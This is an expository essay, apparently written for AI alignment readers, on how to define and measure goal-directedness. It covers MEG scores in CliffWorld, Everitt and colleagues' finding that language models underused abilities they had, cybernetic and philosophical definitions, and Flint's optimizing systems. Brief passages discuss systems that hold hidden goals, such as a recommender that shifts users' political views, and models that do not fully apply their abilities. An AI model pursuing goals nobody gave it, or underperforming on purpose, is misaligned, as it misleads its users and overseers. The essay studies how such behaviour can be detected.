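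The score can't be negative, because random choice is always one of the maximum entropy policies and gives a score of zero. It also can't exceed the sum of log *n* over the system's decisions, because no prediction can have a log-probability above zero. For one choice between two directions, the maximum is log 2, or 0.69, and for ten such choices it is 6.9. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. Larger tasks allow higher scores because they can give the observer more evidence, so comparing the raw scores of two systems on tasks of different sizes would be misleading.

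Finally, the score is zero if the system can't affect the utility. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, and the most unpredictable policy is to choose at random, so predictions based on the goal are no better than chance.

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can calculate the score for every function in some class and take the highest. The class usually contains all the utility functions that depend on some chosen *target variables*. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome must be at least as high as its score for the distant one. In their words, an agent that is goal-directed about next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for it to come about, but may be unable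 to tell whether the system wants the earlier outcome for its own sake.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and at each step wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square towards it. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. They calculated one MEG score for this known reward and another for the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

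The first experiment used policies that made random moves with a frequency between 0.1 and 0.9. As the frequency rose, both scores fell towards zero:

| Frequency of random moves | Known reward | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

MacDermott and colleagues expected this decline, but the score of 2.4 in the first row is surprisingly low. In their second experiment, an optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, so making random moves a tenth of the time removed more than nine-tenths of the score. This is probably because MEG's model agents make minor mistakes much more often than serious ones, while random moves are as common at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else. Only a model with a very low β assigns much probability to so many disastrous steps, and such a model predicts the rest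 of the route badly. MEG therefore also depends on an assumption about mistakes, although a more realistic one than that of Orseau and colleagues.

The second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, using an optimal policy each time. The score for the known reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, but rose slightly to 18.9 for the widest goal. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by noting that more policies do well when a task is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to. They don't discuss the final rise.

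The score for the best utility function stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 throughout. Even when four squares counted as the goal, the optimal policy always headed for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real reward did. An observer who used MEG to discover this agent's goal would therefore conclude that the goal was narrower than what the designers had rewarded, which is accurate for the agent's behaviour in CliffWorld.

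With a single goal square, the search found a utility function that scored 34.3, below the real reward's 37.8. The search adjusts the neural network step by step and can stop before reaching the best function, so its result is only a lower bound. In larger environments, even this search may need too much computation.

### The missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that MEG gives the wrong result when an agent cannot reach its goal. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does will get it any cheese, so every strategy is equally good, and even wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

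The result about causal influence answers this objection. The mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, so its score is zero however it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour, so a score of zero for every behaviour means that nothing the mouse does here is evidence that it wants cheese, which seems right. The mouse may still want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence that a system lacks it.

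The case does reveal a difference between MEG and the intentional stance. A hungry mouse that doesn't know the cheese is gone will probably search the corners where it found cheese before. Dennett's observer would predict this by attributing a false belief to the mouse. MEG calculates the value of each action from how the world really is, so the search scores zero as an attempt to get cheese. More generally, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Bellot and colleagues proved that differences between a system's internal model and the real world limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

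In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the influence result may not cover this case, because an observer could draw a causal model in which the mouse's choice affects what happens next but every outcome has the same utility. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole would then depend on how the observer drew the causal model.

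MacDermott and colleagues state the result in terms of the diagram's arrows, but their proof works whenever all policies achieve the same average utility, as they do in the black hole case. The mouse therefore scores zero on either diagram. It could score higher only if the utility function distinguished between falling in from the left and from the right, and a mouse that always fell in from the left would give some evidence of a preference.

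Rajcic and Søgaard raise a better objection with the case of two mice competing for the same cheese. If mouse A sees mouse B walk away from the cheese, A's best move depends on whether B is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. B's behaviour depends in turn on what it expects A to do. MEG's diagrams don't allow circular causes like this, and game theory can handle them only with further assumptions, such as whether the mice are cooperating. An observer can still calculate a score for A by treating B's policy as a fixed part of the environment. But that score applies only to A's behaviour against that policy, which B might change as soon as A changed its own. The same limitation would affect scores for most AI systems, because they operate around people and other AI systems that adapt to them.

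### Choosing the variables

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that MEG depends heavily on the choice of target variables. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function gives a high value to exactly the actions the system takes and a low value to everything else. A language model that always gave the same answer to the same question would count as perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own text. Every such model would get this result, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

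MacDermott and colleagues respond by leaving actions out of the target variables and using only their effects, such as the squares an agent visits. This isn't always enough, because the effects can reveal which actions were taken. One utility function rewards the circling triangle for being in the right cell of the circle at the right time, and running in circles is the only way to maximise it. If the target variables are the triangle's positions at each of the 25 steps, it therefore gets the highest possible score, 25 × log 4, or 34.7. The other measure gave odds of over 250 million to one that the same triangle was a device.

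MEG has no device hypothesis to prevent this. It requires only that a goal predict better than chance, although Dennett's lectern example showed that a goal should have to predict better than the best description without one. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions instead. A goal that lists 25 cells in order is about as long as a description of the route, so such a penalty would remove most of the triangle's score, but the observer would have to decide how large to make it.

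Leaving a variable out can cause the opposite mistake. A recommendation system that is working to change its users' political views may get a misleadingly low score if nobody measures those views. Similarly, if an AI assistant books flights to wherever its users ask, the destinations alone would show no consistent preference for any city. The goal becomes visible only if the target variables also include the users' requests. Recording an outcome as yes or no can also give a different score from recording it on a fine scale. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

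### Opposite goals and limited abilities

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always runs towards it. This is because multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, including −1, doesn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance was an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. They also offer a version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

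An AI system that reliably harmed people's interests would get the same MEG score for promoting them as one that reliably served them, and overlooking this would be dangerous. The best-fitting β distinguishes the two cases, because it is positive for a system that pursues an outcome and negative for one that avoids it. Anyone who reports a MEG score should therefore report the sign of β with it.

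The score also doesn't separate how hard a system is trying from how good it is at the task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier measures, including both of those above, although Everitt also worked on MEG. A mouse that finds the cheese 60% of the time might be half-hearted, or it might be doing its best with a poor sense of smell. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but this doesn't show that it cared less about the goal in those grids.

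A more detailed causal model can sometimes separate the two explanations. Suppose the mouse's nose is right 60% of the time and the mouse always follows it. If the model includes what the mouse smells, following its nose is the only optimal policy, and the mouse's score rises from 0.02 to the maximum of 0.69. But this works only for limits that the observer can include in the causal model, and a language model's difficulty with planning is much harder to include.

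Everitt and colleagues instead define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its abilities for a given goal. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

The measure gives a score of 1 to a system that makes full use of its abilities, 0 to one that does no better than chance, and a negative score to one that does worse than chance. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The model is first tested on how accurately it can measure a block when that is its only task. The result is used to simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. For example, suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's real towers average 15.9 cm. The real towers are 0.9 cm taller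 than the random ones, which is half of the 1.8 cm gain that the model's ability allows, so the model scores 0.5.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored clearly below 1, often because they didn't take enough measurements to find out which blocks were tallest. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and telling the models to try harder helped only a little. These models are now old, but the results show that an AI system can fail to use an ability it has. Measuring performance alone would make this look like a lack of ability.

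Everitt and colleagues assign the goal themselves and then test how fully a model pursues it, so their measure does not identify which goal a system is pursuing. With MEG and the agent-or-device classifier, an observer can also compare different goals to find which one best predicts the system's behaviour. The observer needs to do this if the system might be pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

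## Convergence as the mark of a goal in cybernetics and philosophy

Dynamical definitions of goal-directedness are older than these measures. Engineers began working on them during the Second World War, and philosophers of science then spent decades looking for conditions that a hunting animal meets but a swinging pendulum does not.

### Negative feedback

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their definition of purpose grew out of this project. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the system has a definite relation in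 space or time to some other object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they add a requirement of *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next, in a way that reduces that distance. They call purposeful behaviour that meets this requirement teleological.

A torpedo that steers towards its target qualifies as goal-directed. A clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, is not towards any final condition. A gun does not either, because someone can fire it at random as easily as at a target.

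Suppose an experimenter moves a grain while a hen is pecking at it. If the hen corrects its aim on the way down, negative feedback is guiding the peck. If the peck is too fast for that, the hen resembles a snake that strikes at a frog before any signal from its eyes could redirect it. Rosenblueth and colleagues count such a strike as purposeful but not teleological. But a hen that misses and pecks again in the new place is using feedback over the series of pecks, so whether its behaviour is teleological depends on how much of it counts as one act.

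A system can count as goal-directed by the feedback test without ever converging on its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots. The error signal then turns it back too sharply, so it overshoots further on the other side, and its swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it lifts a glass of water, until the water spills.

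### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) replaced feedback with a condition that doesn't mention any particular mechanism. In this condition, a starting circumstance affects both the surroundings and the system's response, and the outcome depends on how the two fit together. When a hen pecks at a grain, the starting circumstance is the grain's position just before the peck. That position affects both where the beak lands and where the grain is at that moment, and the outcome is that the two meet.

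Sommerhoff says that the response is *directively correlated* with the surroundings, with respect to the outcome, if there is a range of starting circumstances for which two things are true:

1. A different starting circumstance would have changed both the surroundings and the response.
2. Each of the resulting pairs would have produced the outcome, and mismatched pairs would not.

If the tray has nine squares, there are 9 × 9 = 81 ways to pair a position of the grain with a position of the peck, and the hen eats in only nine of them. A hen that pecks the correct square wherever the experimenter puts the grain meets both conditions. A clockwork hen that always pecks the middle square sometimes hits a grain, but it fails the first condition because its response never changes. Sommerhoff later pointed out that a single peck might not distinguish a realistic-looking clockwork hen from a real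 one. Directive correlation depends on what would have happened if the grain had been elsewhere, so an observer has to move the grain to test for it.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite offered a simpler condition in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). The *variancy* of a system, for a given goal and initial state, is the set of external circumstances in which it would reach that goal. Its behaviour is *plastic* if the variancy has more than one member. On the tray, the real hen's variancy contains all nine positions of the grain, and the clockwork hen's contains one. Braithwaite thought people often learn a variancy from experience. A farmer who has watched hens for years can tell, without knowing how their neck muscles work, that this one will get the grain.

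Ernest Nagel, in lectures published in 1977, combined plasticity with *persistence*. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. The system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system hadn't compensated, so moving the grain during the peck counts as one, but a breeze that ruffles the hen's feathers doesn't.

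A hen that aims correctly at any square but can't correct a peck once it has begun is plastic without being persistent, at least over a single peck. Nagel's main example has both properties. The water content of a person's blood stays near 90% because the kidneys remove more water when it rises and the muscles release more when it falls. The knee-jerk reflex lacks persistence. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) reports that Nagel used this reflex to show that a process can follow a biological program without being goal-directed.

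### The pendulum and the independence requirement

A marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent, like the ball in the valley, and so is a pendulum that swings to rest. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel took it seriously because a definition that covers nearly every process that returns to equilibrium would distinguish goal-directed systems from little else.

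Nagel's solution, taken from Sommerhoff, was to require the variables to be independent, or *orthogonal*. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The hen meets this condition because all 81 pairs are physically possible. For example, a hen could always peck one square to the left of the grain. The marble doesn't, because its distance up the side of the bowl determines the force that pulls it back. No marble could respond to a push by climbing further out, so its return isn't an adjustment that it might have failed to make.

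The test depends on what the laws of nature are, and Suppes notes that Nagel was willing to use the laws known at the time. Nagel observed in 1961 that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were heading for their natural places. Better physics had since removed both from the class of goal-directed things, and might later remove others.

Bedau argues that no version of the requirement works. If it requires only that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the band's length changes with the temperature. If two independent forces must restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the two forces to work together excludes the pendulum above the magnet, but also excludes the kidneys and the muscles, which respond separately to the blood.

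A stricter version requires whatever disturbs the system to be independent of whatever restores it. This excludes too much, since the two are closely linked in any working goal-directed system. Nagel therefore allowed the link as long as the system's own organisation produces it. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. When the governor is detached, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that smashing the bowl would break the marble's link between disturbance and return in the same way. Requiring a more complicated link does not help either. Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another, powering a magnet with a distant waterfall, and making the length of the rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, but the result is still only a very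 complicated pendulum.

Bedau's argument works against Nagel's wording, but the governor and the bowl also differ in their source of energy. The governor only adjusts a valve, and the steam does the work. The marble rolls back using energy from the push. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already excluded such cases by requiring that a purposeful object be the source of the energy in its response, and Heylighen's condition that the attractor be far from equilibrium has a similar effect. Energy conditions have borderline cases too. The whirlpool in a draining bath depends on a continuing flow and forms again after someone stirs it, but few people would say it has a goal.

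Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its movements benefit nothing. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside its head as an organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movements would benefit the animal by helping it stay upright. On this view, a description of a system's dynamics can't be enough to show that it is goal-directed, because it leaves out whether the outcome is good for anyone. As Tugby recounts, Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. The dynamical definition handles this case better than Bedau's, because the weapon would pursue these people as persistently as its intended target, even though killing them benefits nobody and nobody intended it.

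### The empty mousehole

In *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued against Braithwaite using the case of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but there is no mouse for its behaviour to be correlated with, and it never catches one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. A definition that relies on signals from the goal cannot explain what guides the salmon.

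Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the system succeed, but then the cat's crouching fits too many goals. Nothing the cat has done so far shows whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. The obvious fix is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. The cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one had one come out, adjusting its movements as necessary.

Tugby shows that this test can fail in both directions. Suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would have offered the cat salmon at that moment. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. If a bowl of cream had appeared instead, the cat would have gone for it, so by the same test the crouching was directed at cream. Adding "unless something gets in the way" helps only if we can say independently what counts as an obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that prevents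 the outcome, the condition is true of everything, including a marble that would climb out of its bowl unless something prevented it.

The cream is the less serious problem. A defender of the dynamical definition can accept that the cat is disposed to pursue both mice and cream, and then ask which one the crouching depends on. If the cat would leave after seeing the mouse carried off, but would stay even if its owner poured away all the cream in the kitchen, the crouching is aimed at the mouse. This test can also fail in contrived cases, but it's a much better guide than waiting to see what the cat catches.

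Tugby considers no longer defining goals by what would happen. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, and some philosophers think fragility is a real property that explains why the glass would break if struck, not shorthand for the fact that it would. Goal-directedness might be a real power of the same kind, so a cat could have a goal it never achieves. But people would still have to infer which power the cat has from its behaviour or brain, so the proposal is little help to anyone unsure what a system's goal is.

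Okasha is more pessimistic, arguing that no version of Nagel's approach excludes the marble, identifies a single goal for each process, and allows for goals that the system never reaches. He adds that people often pursue a goal only briefly before giving up, and everyone counts their actions as goal-directed even though they are hardly persistent. He thinks the most promising common feature is an inner representation of the goal, in which case goal-directedness would depend on what is stored inside the system.

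### Implicit and explicit goals

The philosopher Trestman proposed in 2012 that goal-directedness covers two properties. *Explicit* goal-directedness requires the system to represent the state it aims for. *Implicit* goal-directedness is purely causal and requires no representation.

Trestman identifies implicit goal-directedness with a causal structure called *coherent dynamical convergence*, but thinks convergence alone is not enough. Sommerhoff's and Nagel's independence requirement excludes the pendulum but still includes other systems that have no goal.

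Either kind can occur without the other. Someone who tries to build a perpetual motion machine has an explicit goal but can't converge on it, because the laws of physics forbid such a machine. *Portia* spiders may be an example of the reverse. They robustly reach their prey by making long detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of it. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider chooses each direction by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see, and the rule happens to lead it to the prey. Although the spider appears to study the route before setting off, it doesn't plan the route or represent it internally.

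With this distinction, the dynamical definition no longer has to explain every case. If the cat at the empty hole has a mouse in mind, its goal is explicit, and a theory of representation should explain why the goal is a mouse and not a bowl of cream. The dynamical definition then covers fewer of the cases that people care about, since many human goals are explicit and people fail to reach many of them.

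### Recent versions

More recent work tries to explain why some systems are plastic and persistent. The biologist Daniel McShea argues that a goal-directed system is *upper-directed*, meaning it moves inside a larger structure that guides it without fixing every movement. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient much bigger than itself. If something knocks it off course, it is usually still inside the gradient and can find its way back. For the same reason, it can start from many different places. The hen is likewise surrounded by light reflected from the grain. In McShea's account, much of the explanation lies outside the system, so the bacterium would stop being goal-directed if the gradient disappeared.

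Heylighen uses the basin of attraction to explain persistence, since a system automatically compensates for any perturbation that doesn't push it out of the basin. Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system, which AI alignment researchers use, is similar. Heylighen also argues that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions. These networks then maintain themselves, and he treats them as a model of the first goal-directed systems and of the origin of life.

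Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors, which form and dissolve as an animal acts, because a permanent attractor would be a poor model of an animal that eats, stops and does something else. They require the animal to start an action in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances or switch strategies while carrying it out, and to end it in a way that makes sense. It can end the action by succeeding and moving on, or by abandoning the goal coherently. This answers Okasha's point about people who give up, because the definition includes giving up for a reason. A hen, for example, would count as goal-directed partly because it stops pecking once the tray is empty.

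Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, object to definitions of goal-directedness that include an explanation of it. Birds might build nests by following a few simple rules, or by using memory and learning, and biologists are still investigating which. A philosopher who says that only one of these mechanisms counts as goal-directed prejudges that question. Hill and colleagues want to describe the phenomenon before looking for its causes, and they use blood clotting as an example because nobody thinks that blood has beliefs or desires.

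Clotting also suggests an answer to the problem of the missing goal object. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. They cannot detect the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, a physical sign that usually accompanies the thing that needs a response. A system that relies on markers can act when that thing is absent, as when a hen pecks at a painted dot. The hen only needs to respond to small pale spots, not to have a mental picture of a grain.

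But if the hen pecks just as reliably at dots as at grains, its behaviour converges on small pale spots, and the dynamical definition gives no reason to say that its goal was grain. Hill and colleagues can say so because they treat the possibility of mistakes as part of goal-directedness. A clot that blocks a healthy artery and a peck at a dot are both mistakes, because neither helps the organism deal with its surroundings. That standard comes from what the organism needs to survive, so a machine with no needs would need a standard from another source.

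## Flint's optimizing systems

The best-known dynamical definition in AI alignment comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint argues that a computer program solving an optimisation problem and a team of people building a house both reach the same result even if something disturbs them along the way. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put up another one the next day. If someone overwrites a number while the right kind of program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has restated several of the field's terms in the essay's vocabulary.

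In Flint's definition, an *optimizing system* tends to evolve towards a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. He adds no energy condition or independence requirement, so a ball rolling into a valley counts. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't count, because moving one of them changes their final arrangement.

Flint says that a system dies when something pushes it out of its basin, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

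### Why the optimiser is part of the system

Flint's definition treats the thing that optimises, such as a builder, and the thing it works on, such as a house, as parts of one system, although people usually separate them. He imagines builders, their food and bricks inside a sealed chamber, and asks whether this physical system ends up containing a house.

He does this partly because builders are made of the same kind of matter as bricks and obey the same laws. In their work on embedded agency, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski showed how theories go wrong when they treat an agent as separate from its world. For example, such theories make it hard to design an agent that improves its own thinking, because they assume that thinking affects the world only through the agent's actions. Flint also thinks that many optimizing systems, such as trees, don't divide into two parts. He therefore treats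 the division as a matter of degree and calls it *duality*. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and a tree has very little.

Flint proposes two other measures. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation the system can recover from, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to a different part of the road, but not if someone scrambles the code in its computer. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target set without making it worse at reaching it. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it put the vase somewhere else.

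Suppose a robot's goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball rolling on its own will stop there, but the robot can lift it over. Flint concludes that the robot makes the system more robust. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. Whether the system is more robust overall depends on which perturbations are likely, and Flint gives no formula for weighing them.

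Reversing a plus or minus sign in the code could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint suggests that this sort of change may indicate something like agency, because whoever can make it can choose where the system will go.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Flint contrasts his definition with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky looks at an outcome and asks how unlikely it is that chance would have produced anything as good. Given an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best, the optimisation power in bits is

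log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

An agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. Counting doesn't work if there are infinitely many outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the probability that the outcome would have been at least as good by default. Each extra bit halves that probability, and 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

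A single outcome is enough to calculate this score, whereas Flint's definition also depends on what would have happened from other starting points. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one scores 20 bits, even though they would have lost if different numbers had been drawn. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimiser, but here the evidence is weak because someone was likely to win. Conversely, a thermostat that brings a room back to about 20°C after every disturbance scores only 1 bit if the room would be close to that temperature half of the time anyway.

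A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits of optimisation, although it is no harder. Flint would instead ask whether the person pressing the button would still find it if someone moved it.

Yudkowsky's measure belongs to the predictive family. He thinks an observer should take the intentional stance only if no description without a goal does better, the test that excludes Dennett's lectern. According to Yudkowsky, the goal is worth mentioning when people can disturb a system and can't predict its detailed steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Flint's builders fit this description very well. Flint's definition keeps the disturbances and the narrow outcome but drops the observer's predictions.

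### Trees, satellites, bottle caps, livers and the universe

Flint imagines a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, that contains soil, air and one tree. In the vast majority of possible arrangements, the atoms in the cube would form a uniform gas. The target set contains the arrangements in which the tree is fully grown, and the basin contains every arrangement with a living tree, even if it is still a seed. If someone strips the tree's leaves or cuts off a branch, it will keep growing, and many species will sprout again from a stump. The damage may change the tree's final shape, but every full-grown shape is in the target set.

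Flint rejects the idea that the tree's DNA does the optimising. Every cell has its own copy, so altering one copy makes little difference, and DNA can't do anything without the rest of the cell. Flint also rejects natural selection as the optimiser. It explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't something inside the cube that makes this tree grow.

Flint correctly says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Later in the essay, he gives a satellite as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop of states that a system settles into, and says that such a loop is a target set. But a system returns to a limit cycle after a small push, and a satellite would do this only if it had thrusters to correct its course.

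The bottle cap example comes from the alignment researcher Daniel Filan, who pointed out that some definitions would count the cap as an optimiser because it keeps water in a small space. Flint's definition excludes it because the basin and the target set are identical, since water that starts inside stays inside and water that starts outside doesn't get in. This reasoning doesn't exclude a museum guard who keeps a painting on the wall but would never chase a thief who had got away with it. The state of the gallery includes the people in it, and the guard moves the gallery from states in which a thief is reaching for the painting to states in which nobody is, so the basin is larger than the target set.

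Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system with a high bank balance as its target, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. He thinks there is no answer to which part does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. The liver and the body that supplies it also form an optimizing system with a target unrelated to money, because if surgeons remove half of a healthy liver, the rest grows until it is about as large as the original.

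The universe as a whole evolves towards maximum disorder, according to the second law of thermodynamics. But nearly all possible arrangements of matter are close to maximum disorder, so the target set takes up almost the entire basin. Flint concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

The second law of thermodynamics also affects Flint's other examples, because anything in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only whether the system converges up to some time *T*. However, whether a closed system can strictly have an attractor depends on how one describes its states.

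### The square-root program

Flint's main example from computing is a short program that finds √2 by *gradient descent*, which means repeatedly moving an estimate downhill on a function. The function is (*x*² − 2)², which is zero at √2 and −√2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). The program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from its estimate:

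new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

The program stops when the size of the slope is less than 0.00000001. From a starting estimate of 1, the first update gives 1.004, and it reaches 1.41421356 after about 1,300 updates.

Most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites an important variable while they are running. This one usually recovers. If someone changes the estimate to 10, the next two updates bring it down to 6.08 and 5.23, and it continues towards √2. Flint says that the target set is √2 and that the basin contains every number the computer can represent. The second claim is wrong, which is easier to see if we rewrite the update as

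new *x* = *x* × (1.008 − 0.004*x*²).

The factor in brackets is positive when *x*² is less than 252, that is, when *x* is between −15.87 and 15.87. A positive estimate below 15.87 therefore stays positive. After the first update it is at most 6.16, and from there it moves steadily towards √2 without overshooting. Negative estimates above −15.87 move towards −√2 in the same way. An estimate of exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero.

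If the estimate is more than 15.87 from zero, the factor is negative and the estimate changes sign. If it is also less than about 22.4 (the square root of 502) from zero, each update moves it closer to zero until it is within 15.87, and it then converges to the root with the same sign. Beyond 22.4, each update changes the sign and moves the estimate further from zero.

| Starting estimate | Next estimates | Result |
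|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008 | −√2 |
| 0 | none | stops at 0 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46 | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, 45,400 | grows until the program crashes |

The stopping rule causes another problem. Near zero the slope is about −8*x*, so a program that starts within about 0.00000000125 of zero stops immediately and returns its starting estimate. This range is tiny, but it contains about 49% of all numbers in the standard 64-bit format, because the format can represent a huge number of very small values. About 50% are beyond 22.4 in either direction, and fewer than 2% lead to either root.

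Flint's broader point still holds, since the program recovers from any change that keeps the estimate between these limits. A smaller step size would widen them. With a step size of 0.00001, the estimate diverges only beyond about 224, but the program needs about a hundred times as many updates. Anyone can check Flint's mistake because his definition requires him to name a target set and a basin, and they can then calculate whether the program gets from the basin to the target set.

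### Kosoy's objection about learning

Flint thinks optimizing systems are a broader class than goal-directed agents. A robot with the goal of moving a ball belongs to both classes, while a tree is an optimizing system but not an agent. A program that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimizing system.

In a review of *The ground of optimization*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that Flint never explains what separates agents from other optimizing systems. Kosoy answers that agents also learn. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. A definition that ignores learning groups the dangers of AI with pandemics, runaway global warming and vacuum bubbles, which are hypothetical regions of lower-energy space that would expand and destroy everything in their path. Each of these dangers would require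 very different protection. Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, since trees are not AI systems.

Flint can accept that a pandemic is an optimizing system, because he never claimed that all such systems are agents. He can also include some learning in the definition by making the basin wider. Suppose a vase could be in any of ten rooms and a robot has to bring it to the kitchen. If the basin includes all ten positions, the robot will converge only if it can find out where the vase is.

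A wide basin isn't enough to answer Kosoy, though, because a vacuum bubble would expand through almost any arrangement of matter without sensing it. Sommerhoff's directive correlation does better because it requires the system's response to vary with its circumstances. The robot goes to whichever room the vase is in, and would fail if it went to the wrong one, whereas the bubble expands the same way whatever is in front of it. Kosoy is right that Flint's definition doesn't separate the dangers of AI from other dangers, and it needs at least one more condition to do so.

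Kosoy adds that "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system still inside its basin will converge anyway. This is true if the state includes everything a perturbation could change, as it does in Flint's examples. It would not be true if the state included only the ball's position, because someone could then build a barrier without changing the state.

### Wentworth's one-shot solver

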